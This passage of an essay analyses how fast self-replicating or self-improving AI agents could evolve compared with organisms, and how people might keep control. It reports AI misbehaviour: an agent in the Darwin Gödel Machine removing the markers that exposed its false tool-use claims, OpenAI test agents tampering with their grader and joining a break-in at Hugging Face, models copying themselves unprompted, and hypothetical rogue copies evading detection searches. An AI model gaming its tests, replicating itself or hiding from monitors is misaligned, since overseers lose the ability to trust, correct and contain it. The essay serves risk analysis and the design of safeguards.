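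Critics mainly object that the tests did not demonstrate self-replication. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". The objection is a good reason to doubt that such replicators are imminent, but it has less bearing on the doubling time, which estimates how fast one would spread if it existed.

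A population of a million exact copies has a mutation supply of zero, so a self-replicating model could adapt only if copying introduced errors or the model rewrote parts of itself.

Even then, a better version could take a long time to spread. Suppose the original doubles every 3 days and a variant doubles every 2.5. The ratio of variant to original doubles every 15 days, so the variant needs about 300 days to go from one copy in a million to half of all copies. The original would probably have run out of devices long before that.

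Small models on cheap hardware would also generate improvements slowly. According to The Dispute Index, a model running on such devices in one of Anthropic's tests produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 1,000 words an hour.

### Copies make the same mistakes

Running more copies of a model adds less search than their number suggests, because the copies tend to fail on the same problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) had a model try to fix the same software faults up to 250 times. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt at each. If every attempt had had an independent 15.9 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would have fixed 97 per cent, but 250 attempts fixed only 56 per cent. The extra attempts helped a great deal, but the model kept failing on many of the same faults.

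Different models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Copies of a single model presumably share mistakes even more often.

When copies vote or average their estimates, statisticians have a formula for how many independent judges they are worth. If any two of the *n* copies have correlation *r*, the effective number is

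*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 copies and 10,000 copies are each equivalent to about ten independent judges, and adding more copies can't raise that number above ten. The formula doesn't apply directly to a search, where one success is enough, but shared blind spots limit a search in a similar way. In biology, effective population size corrects a head count for a different reason, and the correction can be just as large.

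People can reduce the overlap by giving the copies different instructions or information, or by using different models. OpenAI assigned groups of agents to different approaches. Without that division, many of the 10,000 agents might have spent their 88 hours on the same few ideas.

### Paying to test each variant

A bacterium tests a mutation by living with it, which costs no money, but developers have to pay to test each new AI agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. The average for the whole run was lower, at $275 per new agent, because some agents failed after the first ten tasks. Each of Lenski's flasks holds at least 5 million bacteria, and making and testing 5 million agents at that average would cost about $1.4 billion per generation.

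Testing agents on fewer tasks costs less but makes their scores noisier. For an agent that solves half of all tasks, a score from 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. That is too large to reliably detect a one-point improvement, and a lucky agent could easily beat a better one. Developer-run selection therefore loses good variants to chance, as natural selection does. Cutting the standard error to half a point would take 10,000 tasks and cost about $58,000 for each agent.

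Many later systems try to save on tests. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) used 60 tasks from each of two larger benchmarks to keep costs down. *Group-Evolving Agents* cost about $13,000 per run, most of it for evaluation. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* limited one experiment to 1,024 evaluations. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* instead scores changes to the code before running them.

How hard it is to test a new version depends heavily on the task. A computer can automatically check a formal proof or score a solution to any of AlphaEvolve's problems. Finding out whether a new version gives better medical advice can take months, and that wait adds to the generation time. An unsupervised replicator would not need a separate test, because a version that failed to copy itself would leave no copies. The owners of the devices it ran on would pay for the computing.

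### Mutations with some foresight

Developers can manage with far fewer variants than bacteria need because each variant is more likely to be an improvement. Most new cells of Lenski's original strain carry no mutation, and only about one mutation in 600 is beneficial. If changes to AI agents were useful only that often, 80 changes would have about a one in eight chance of including a useful one. The Darwin Gödel Machine found enough useful changes in 80 attempts to more than double its score.

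This is directed variation, in which whatever proposes the changes has some information about what will work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, an earlier system, Evolution through Large Models, used language models as "intelligent mutation operators". The parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had even more information, because it could read the records of its own failures before deciding what to change.

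A language model can also write all the parts of a feature's code at once, so it can often skip a fitness valley, as bacteria do when they acquire a finished gene from another cell.

Directed variation may miss some useful changes, though, because a model tends to propose plausible ones and many of its suggestions are alike. Random mutation is far more wasteful but lacks this bias, and it sometimes produces solutions that no engineer would have considered. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine partly offset the model's bias by keeping a varied set of older versions to build on.

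### Giving an improvement to every copy

In a population of a million, a mutation with a 5 per cent advantage needs 553 generations to replace the old type, because every carrier has to descend from the first one. With software, a developer can install an improvement on every existing copy in the time it takes to send a file, so the spreading time does not depend on the size of the advantage (*s*) and hardly depends on the population size (*N*).

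Sharing also reduces clonal interference. If one line of agents has found a better way to edit files and another a better way to check its work, a developer can try to put both into the same agent. The combination may fail, since software changes often conflict, but neither improvement has to be lost just because the two arose in separate lineages.

Improvements can carry over to other models and other kinds of task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark it had not evolved on, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent.

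Sharing an improvement instantly requires a connection to all the copies and permission to change them. A company has both for a model that runs on its own computers. It can also use that connection to withdraw a bad change, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o. Copies scattered across household devices would first have to locate one another and accept one another's changes. Otherwise, an improvement would spread only as fast as the copies that carried it.

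### How many variants per generation?

If variants are costly and copies overlap, a developer has to decide how many to make. Lo and Zhao study this choice in a mathematical model that compares three kinds of evolution.

In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, and the environment determines which one works. Individuals that choose the other one leave no offspring. If action A works 40 per cent of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 40 per cent of its members choose A, because a lineage that always made the same choice would eventually die out. The environment then changes so that A works 60 per cent of the time. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. The question is how many generations the population needs to recover 99 per cent of its lost growth.

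Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, and the population improves only as the descendants of the few well-adapted individuals replace the rest. Recovery takes about 145 generations. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. If each generation closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap to the best behaviour, recovery takes 22 generations.

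Under agent-directed evolution, individuals also produce *n* variants of their behaviour in each generation. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction *ρ*. An evaluator picks the best variant, and learning then continues from it as before. With one variant per generation and *ρ* = 0.5, recovery takes 6.2 generations.

Lo and Zhao measure the long-run speed by how fast the lost growth shrinks. If learning closes a fraction *λ* of the gap per generation, the speed is

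speed = −2 ln(1 − *λ*) + 2*G*

where *G* is the average contribution of the best variant. When a variant can close the whole gap (*ρ* = 1), *G* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*n*, which keeps growing, though ever more slowly. When *ρ* is below 1, *G* can never exceed −ln(1 − *ρ*).

More variants always speed up recovery, so an agent that cares only about speed should make as many as it can. But most of the benefit comes from the first few. With *ρ* = 0.5, recovery takes 6.2 generations with one variant, 4.1 with five and 3.7 with twenty. By the formula, recovery with unlimited variants would be only about 1.9 times as fast as with one. Large asexual populations show similar diminishing returns, but for a different reason.

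If variants cost money, there is a best number. Suppose that each generation has a fixed cost of 1 and each variant adds *c*. The total cost of adapting is then roughly proportional to

(1 + *cn*)/speed

This falls and then rises as *n* increases. With *c* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.1, it is lowest with nine variants when *ρ* is 1, five when *ρ* is 0.5 and three when *ρ* is 0.2. When *ρ* is 0.005, it is lowest with none. An agent should therefore search less on harder problems, where each attempt achieves little, and when it learns quickly without searching. If each variant uses as many resources as the rest of the generation (*c* = 1), the formula gives one as the best number of variants when *ρ* is 0.5.

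If the agent has to test its variants one after another, the same numbers are best for speed, because each test makes the generation longer. Making thousands of variants at a time makes sense only for someone who can test them in parallel and cares much more about time than money. Lo and Zhao give OpenAI's 10,000 agents as an example.

The comparison between 145, 22 and 6.2 generations generously assumes that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always identifies the best one. The Darwinian population has no mutation and starts with very few well-adapted members, which accounts for much of its delay. If learning closes only 1 per cent of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution needs 223 generations and is slower than natural selection alone. The model also doesn't specify the length of a generation, which could be eight hours for a coding agent or months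 for a newly trained model.

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent then improves just as quickly by the evaluator's measure, but it settles on the wrong behaviour, and making more variants only gets it there sooner. They cite a Darwin Gödel Machine experiment in which the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers relied on to detect these false claims.

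## Whether fast-iterating AI agents would outrun human response

The worry that AI could outrun human response combines the claim that AI systems will adapt faster than organisms with the claim that adaptation will carry them out of human control. Hendrycks made both claims in 2023. He regards natural selection as already at work, because AI companies copy and extend the systems that succeed in the market and drop the rest. This selection would favour systems that are good at spreading, even at people's expense.

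The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a more cautious case in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026. They think AI could soon evolve in a fully Darwinian way, but they don't claim that it already does. In their breeder scenario, people decide which systems reproduce, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In their ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves without anyone choosing which ones reproduce, as in Tierra.

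### Why AI might evolve faster and escape more easily

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, gives two reasons to expect AI systems to adapt quickly. They can inherit acquired traits, and they can improve by design instead of waiting for a beneficial mutation to arise by chance. If a mouse learns to avoid a trap, its offspring must still learn this for themselves, whereas a program can pass on what it has learned by copying a file.

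Müller and colleagues also expect AI to be harder to control than livestock. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which have little effect on whether a farmer can keep a cow in a field. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or get around restrictions.

Attempts at containment could make this worse. The researchers argue that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps a system escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistance.

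Suppose that one of a million rogue copies of a program has a change that hides it from the software that searches for them, and that it passes this change to its own copies. A search deletes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies, leaving about 1,000 of them and the hidden one. If the survivors multiply back to a million, about 1,000 are now hidden. A second search leaves roughly equal numbers of hidden and ordinary copies, and if the survivors multiply again, almost all those left after a third search are hidden. But if all the original copies are identical, the survivors of the first search escaped by chance, and the next search works as well as the last.

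### Bred or feral

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* that people have domesticated AI, because companies, customers and regulators all select the obedient and helpful systems they want. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* applies this argument to the *PNAS* paper, and a condensed version appeared in *PNAS* in July 2026.

Boudry accepts that AI could become dangerous if it went feral, meaning that it reproduced in the wild without human supervision, and thinks this is likely to happen eventually. The dispute is mainly about how close it is. Boudry thinks the Darwin Gödel Machine does not bring it closer, because people chose the tests that determined which agents reproduced.

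Boudry also doubts that more capable AI would want to escape. Developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs have not become harder to control. In his view, a drive for dominance would have to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But the chess comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may be able to edit files, run commands and use the internet.

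Openly released models make human control harder to define. Anyone can copy and modify them, so Müller and colleagues think they resemble an ecosystem more than a farm. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, as when medieval farmers produced crop varieties through countless separate decisions, and that breeders' varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way. That is a fair point about the average system, but one group that breeds a program for hacking could do great harm whatever everyone else prefers. Boudry would blame that harm on human intentions instead of evolution, but people would have just as little time to respond.

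Müller and colleagues say in their published reply that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour. Such tests can miss rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a catastrophic failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million copies each doing one task a day would fail about 300 times a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts the risk but notes that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genes.

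The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, or by breaking into other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Since the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they want regulation before the danger is certain. Boudry objects that such precaution ignores the harm of doing without a technology, and gives the example of countries that avoided nuclear power and burned more fossil fuel as a result. But Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on the measure that matters most here.

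They also disagree about an analogy with COVID-19. The *PNAS* paper asks whether AI is nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry points out that the virus's lineage had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant that people knew the routes by which such diseases arise and could have regulated those routes more strictly.

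AI agents may behave dangerously without selection in the wild. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 test at OpenAI involving about 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents came from ordinary development, not from thousands of generations in the wild. That counts against Boudry's account of how dangerous behaviour arises, but it is not evidence that such behaviour would evolve further.

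### Three days or ten minutes

Even if dangerous traits take thousands of generations to evolve, they could still appear quickly if generations are short. Five thousand generations take 41 years at three days each, but only five weeks at ten minutes each.

The same goes for the spread of an existing variant. According to the sweep formula, a variant with a 10 per cent advantage (*s* = 0.1) takes about 276 generations to spread through a constant population of a million copies. The table also shows how long a new variant takes to arise by blind mutation if one copy in a billion has the necessary change. The last row is for an adaptation that needs two such changes, the first of which has no effect alone.

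| Stage | 3-day generation | 10-minute generation |
|---|---|---|
| Spread from one copy to 1 per cent | 9 months | 15 hours |
| Spread from 1 to 50 per cent | 4.5 months | 8 hours |
| Whole sweep | 2.3 years | 2 days |
| Wait for a variant that needs one change | 41 years | 5 weeks |
| Wait for a variant that needs two changes | 820,000 years | 1,900 years |

With three-day generations, people could respond to many variants in time. Updating the COVID-19 vaccine for Omicron took 280 days, and the hypothetical variant would have barely passed 1 per cent by then. With ten-minute generations, it would be in the majority within a day, while OpenAI took about two days just to recognise that its GPT-4o update was too flattering.

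Three days is close to the doubling time that Zhou and Freeman expect for a model spreading between household devices. Ten minutes would be very fast for a language model, because sending a 10-gigabyte file at 100 megabits a second takes about 13 minutes, not counting the time the new copy needs to find a machine and do anything. The variant's 10 per cent advantage would also have to show within those ten minutes, which is plausible for copying speed but not for skill at a task that takes hours.

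A harmful program that already works can do damage by copying itself, without a sweep. A program that doubles every ten minutes goes from one copy to a million in about three hours and twenty minutes, and one that doubles every three days takes two months. Selection between variants matters later, when people have found a countermeasure and the program has to change to survive it.

Blind mutation would often be too slow to outrun human response. Even at ten minutes a generation, the wait for two changes is 1,900 years, and exact copying would produce no new variants. Shorter generations therefore make an existing program much more dangerous, but they don't necessarily help it develop new abilities.

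Directed variation removes most of this wait. If one in 1,000 proposed changes is useful and each copy proposes one change per generation, a million copies produce about 1,000 useful changes per generation. A language model can also write two changes at once when both are needed. The agents would still need time to find out which changes work.

A directed process can keep up with a blind one that has much shorter generations. In Lo and Zhao's comparison of types of evolution, blind selection needed about 145 generations to adapt and agent-directed search needed 6.2. The blind process would take about a day with ten-minute generations, while the directed one would take about two days with eight-hour generations, roughly the time the Darwin Gödel Machine needed to make and test an agent. A rule that only slowed copying could therefore leave much of the danger in place.

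### The comparison with malware

Computer viruses and worms are the closest existing thing to feral AI. Boudry notes that they have been spreading since the 1980s, with billions of machines to infect, and that some change their own code to avoid detection. Yet they have not taken over the internet. Defenders have updated their protection long before any virus reached every computer, and Boudry expects a similar arms race with feral AI.

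Malware has sometimes spread faster than people could respond, though. In January 2003, infections by a worm called Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, as David Moore and colleagues reported that year. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many users had not installed it. Slammer disrupted networks by flooding them with traffic, but it had no instructions to destroy data. When network operators blocked the traffic it relied on, it couldn't change to get around the block.

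Malware that alters its own code mostly changes its appearance. People find new ways to break in and write them into new programs. The history of malware is therefore good evidence that very fast copying need not lead to catastrophe, but weaker evidence about a program that could look for new ways in by itself.

Boudry also takes comfort from biology, where parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. On this view, an arms race would become an existential threat only if a rogue AI improved so quickly that it won permanently before anyone could react. But people would also want to prevent much of the harm that falls short of extinction. HIV, for example, has killed tens of millions of people without coming close to wiping out humanity.

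### Selecting systems that pass the test

Boudry says AI systems only appear to deceive people, because a system's future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. But developers choose which models to keep and extend partly based on test results, and a model that misleads its testers may get better results. Its spread would then depend on deception, even though people still fully control its reproduction.

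*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) analyses such a case, in which each AI program designs its successors and people decide how much computing power each program gets. That amount is the program's fitness. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, so a line of descent never returns to an earlier design. The programs cannot communicate with one another or change how they design successors in response to what people do.

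Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because a program may design successors worse than itself. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance, *η*, of producing a "locked" copy, which then makes only exact copies of itself.

Locking matters because it preserves good designs. Suppose the highest fitness is 2, meaning that the fittest programs double in number each generation, and *η* is 10 per cent. Unlocked programs can multiply by at most 1.8 each generation, because at least a tenth of their offspring are locked. Locked programs with the highest fitness double, so the ratio of their number to that of unlocked programs grows at least a thousandfold in 66 generations.

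Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its success at deceiving the people who judge it, in which case evolution favours both. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures of performance instead of human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving human judges, but automatic tests also have weaknesses. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, for example, an agent removed the markers that its test relied on. The theorem also gives no timetable, so it does not settle whether people would notice the problem early enough.

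Eicher (2026) studied a similar problem with a computer simulation in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a score on a safety test and a true value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants, while true value has no direct effect on reproduction.

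The outcome depended mainly on how closely test scores matched the beliefs' true values. When the two were unrelated, about 35 per cent of beliefs in the final population were deceptive, and when they matched perfectly, none were. In a version with separate groups of good, neutral and deceptive beliefs, the deceptive group made up a tenth of the beliefs available at the start, but 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. This comparison probably overstates the increase, because some beliefs from the neutral group also score well and do harm.

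Eicher then tried several safeguards. On its own, rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the models' average true value. Using evaluators who gradually got better at recognising harmful beliefs cut the deceptive share by 4 percentage points, but it also lowered the models' test scores, which Eicher expects would make this safeguard commercially unattractive. Combining both safeguards with mutation cut the deceptive share by 9 points and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher did not test these three measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all of them were necessary. The beliefs are abstract numbers, and the percentages are not forecasts for real models.

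A bad test can do lasting damage even if natural selection eventually corrects it. Suppose that in Lo and Zhao's model of directed search, the best behaviour is to choose an action 60 per cent of the time, but the evaluator rewards choosing it 55 per cent of the time. The agents get close to 55 per cent within about six generations. The few individuals that already choose correctly leave more descendants, but their advantage is only about 0.5 per cent per generation. If they start as one in 10,000, they need about 1,800 generations to become the majority.

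### Punishment and drift

Lo and Zhao's coevolution model quantifies the claim that imperfect containment selects for escape. In the model, people limit the reproduction of AI systems that they judge to be self-serving, but they misjudge 10 per cent of systems. In one example, helping people reduces a system's reproduction by 10 per cent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent and escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent.

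In this example, genuine help wins only if the penalty cuts a system's reproduction by about 12 to 56 per cent. With a weaker penalty, systems do better by openly serving themselves. With a stronger one, they do better by pretending to help, because pretence always works in the model while honest systems are sometimes penalised by mistake. Imperfect control therefore does not always favour evasion, as Müller and colleagues suggest, but harsher control can. If pretending took less effort than helping, no penalty would favour genuine help.

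Lo and Zhao also ask what happens if people stop controlling which systems reproduce. Helping people might still pay, because people could give preference to helpful systems when they restore AI after a shared failure, such as a power cut. If people always identify the helpful systems and no system can restore itself, selection favours helping in a fraction of cases equal to

*p*/*c*

where *p* is the chance of such a failure per generation and *c* is the share of resources that helping costs. (The fraction cannot exceed 1.) With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, systems would help 20 per cent of the time. The favoured level is lower if people make mistakes, and it can fall to zero if systems are good at restoring themselves.

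The move towards the favoured level can be very slow. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases that began with mostly helpful systems, and the median time to come within 5 percentage points of that level ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, and there are 50 per human generation in the simulation. The change therefore takes 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,300 years.

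People would have plenty of time to respond, but they might not see a reason to, as with the early spread of HIV. During the first human generation, systems still helped at least 87 per cent of the time on average, although in the long run they helped between 20 and 48 per cent of the time.

The result provides little evidence about AI that evolves much faster. At ten minutes each, 600 to 2,200 generations would take only 4 to 15 days, but the model's failure rates and costs are also per generation. A failure that strikes once in 20 generations would happen about every three hours, which is implausible for power cuts. The simulation also selects among behaviours present from the start, so it leaves out any time that systems might save by redesigning themselves.

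Even in this model, some changes are much faster. If people restore systems regardless of how helpful they are, and helping lowers a system's fitness by 5 per cent per generation, always-helpful systems decline by about 92 per cent relative to unhelpful ones within one human generation.

### What could restore the balance

A company that hosts a model can recall every copy at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and recalling a million copies takes about as long as recalling a thousand. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and with ten-minute generations a bad variant could be in the majority by then. A company might also hesitate to switch off a system that hospitals or banks depend on, unless those institutions have a backup.

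Slowing reproduction would give the company more time to respond. The *PNAS* abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, recommends measures that "gate replication". If a host required one day of tests before any version could reproduce, the 276-generation sweep would take nine months instead of two days. The delay alone would slow the spread, even if the tests missed some bad variants. But a company in a hurry would have a strong incentive to shorten the wait, and stolen copies would not have to wait at all.

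Limits on computing power are less effective than they sound if they only reduce the number of copies or variants. In a large asexual population, cutting the population from a billion to a million only roughly halves the speed of blind adaptation. Directed search also has diminishing returns from extra variants. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, cutting variants per generation from ten to five lengthens adaptation only from 3.9 to 4.1 generations. Limits would do more if they made each generation longer, for example by slowing the training of new models. Limits are easiest to enforce in large data centres, but small, openly released models can run on household devices.

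Automated defence could shorten response times. Boudry expects people to use well-behaved AI systems to hunt down feral ones. Software can watch for new threats all day and react in seconds. But finding a flaw quickly helps little if people take weeks to install the patch, and organisations have recently become slower at patching.

Defenders could also use several methods at once, as doctors do when treating HIV. If two independent methods each miss one rogue copy in 1,000, together they miss about one in a million. If defenders instead use them one after the other, and survivors have time to multiply in between, the program has a chance to adapt to each in turn. The methods have to be independent, though, and two defences built on the same language model may well miss the same copies. Anyone who can download a public defence model can also practise evading it in private.

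Rules made in advance save the time that legislatures and regulators would otherwise need during an emergency. Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be central and complete. To apply such a rule, regulators would have to know which systems it covers. Rana and Singh's *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" with measurable thresholds. The assessment would examine the whole system around a model, since a model that cannot evolve alone might do so once it has tools, memory and permission to make copies. A threshold could still miss a system that changes after the assessment, and a ban on self-replicating agents would not stop someone willing to break it.

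These measures are weakest once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can take down the original download, but not the copies people have already saved. Users can remove safeguards, train the model further and run it on computers that no regulator monitors. A later patch reaches only the users who choose to install it. Developers therefore have the most control before release, when they can test how easily people could turn the model into a self-replicating system and decide not to publish it. They could also first offer the model only through their own servers for several months. This would give them time to find some problems while they could still withdraw the model, but it would not reveal everything users might do with the weights.
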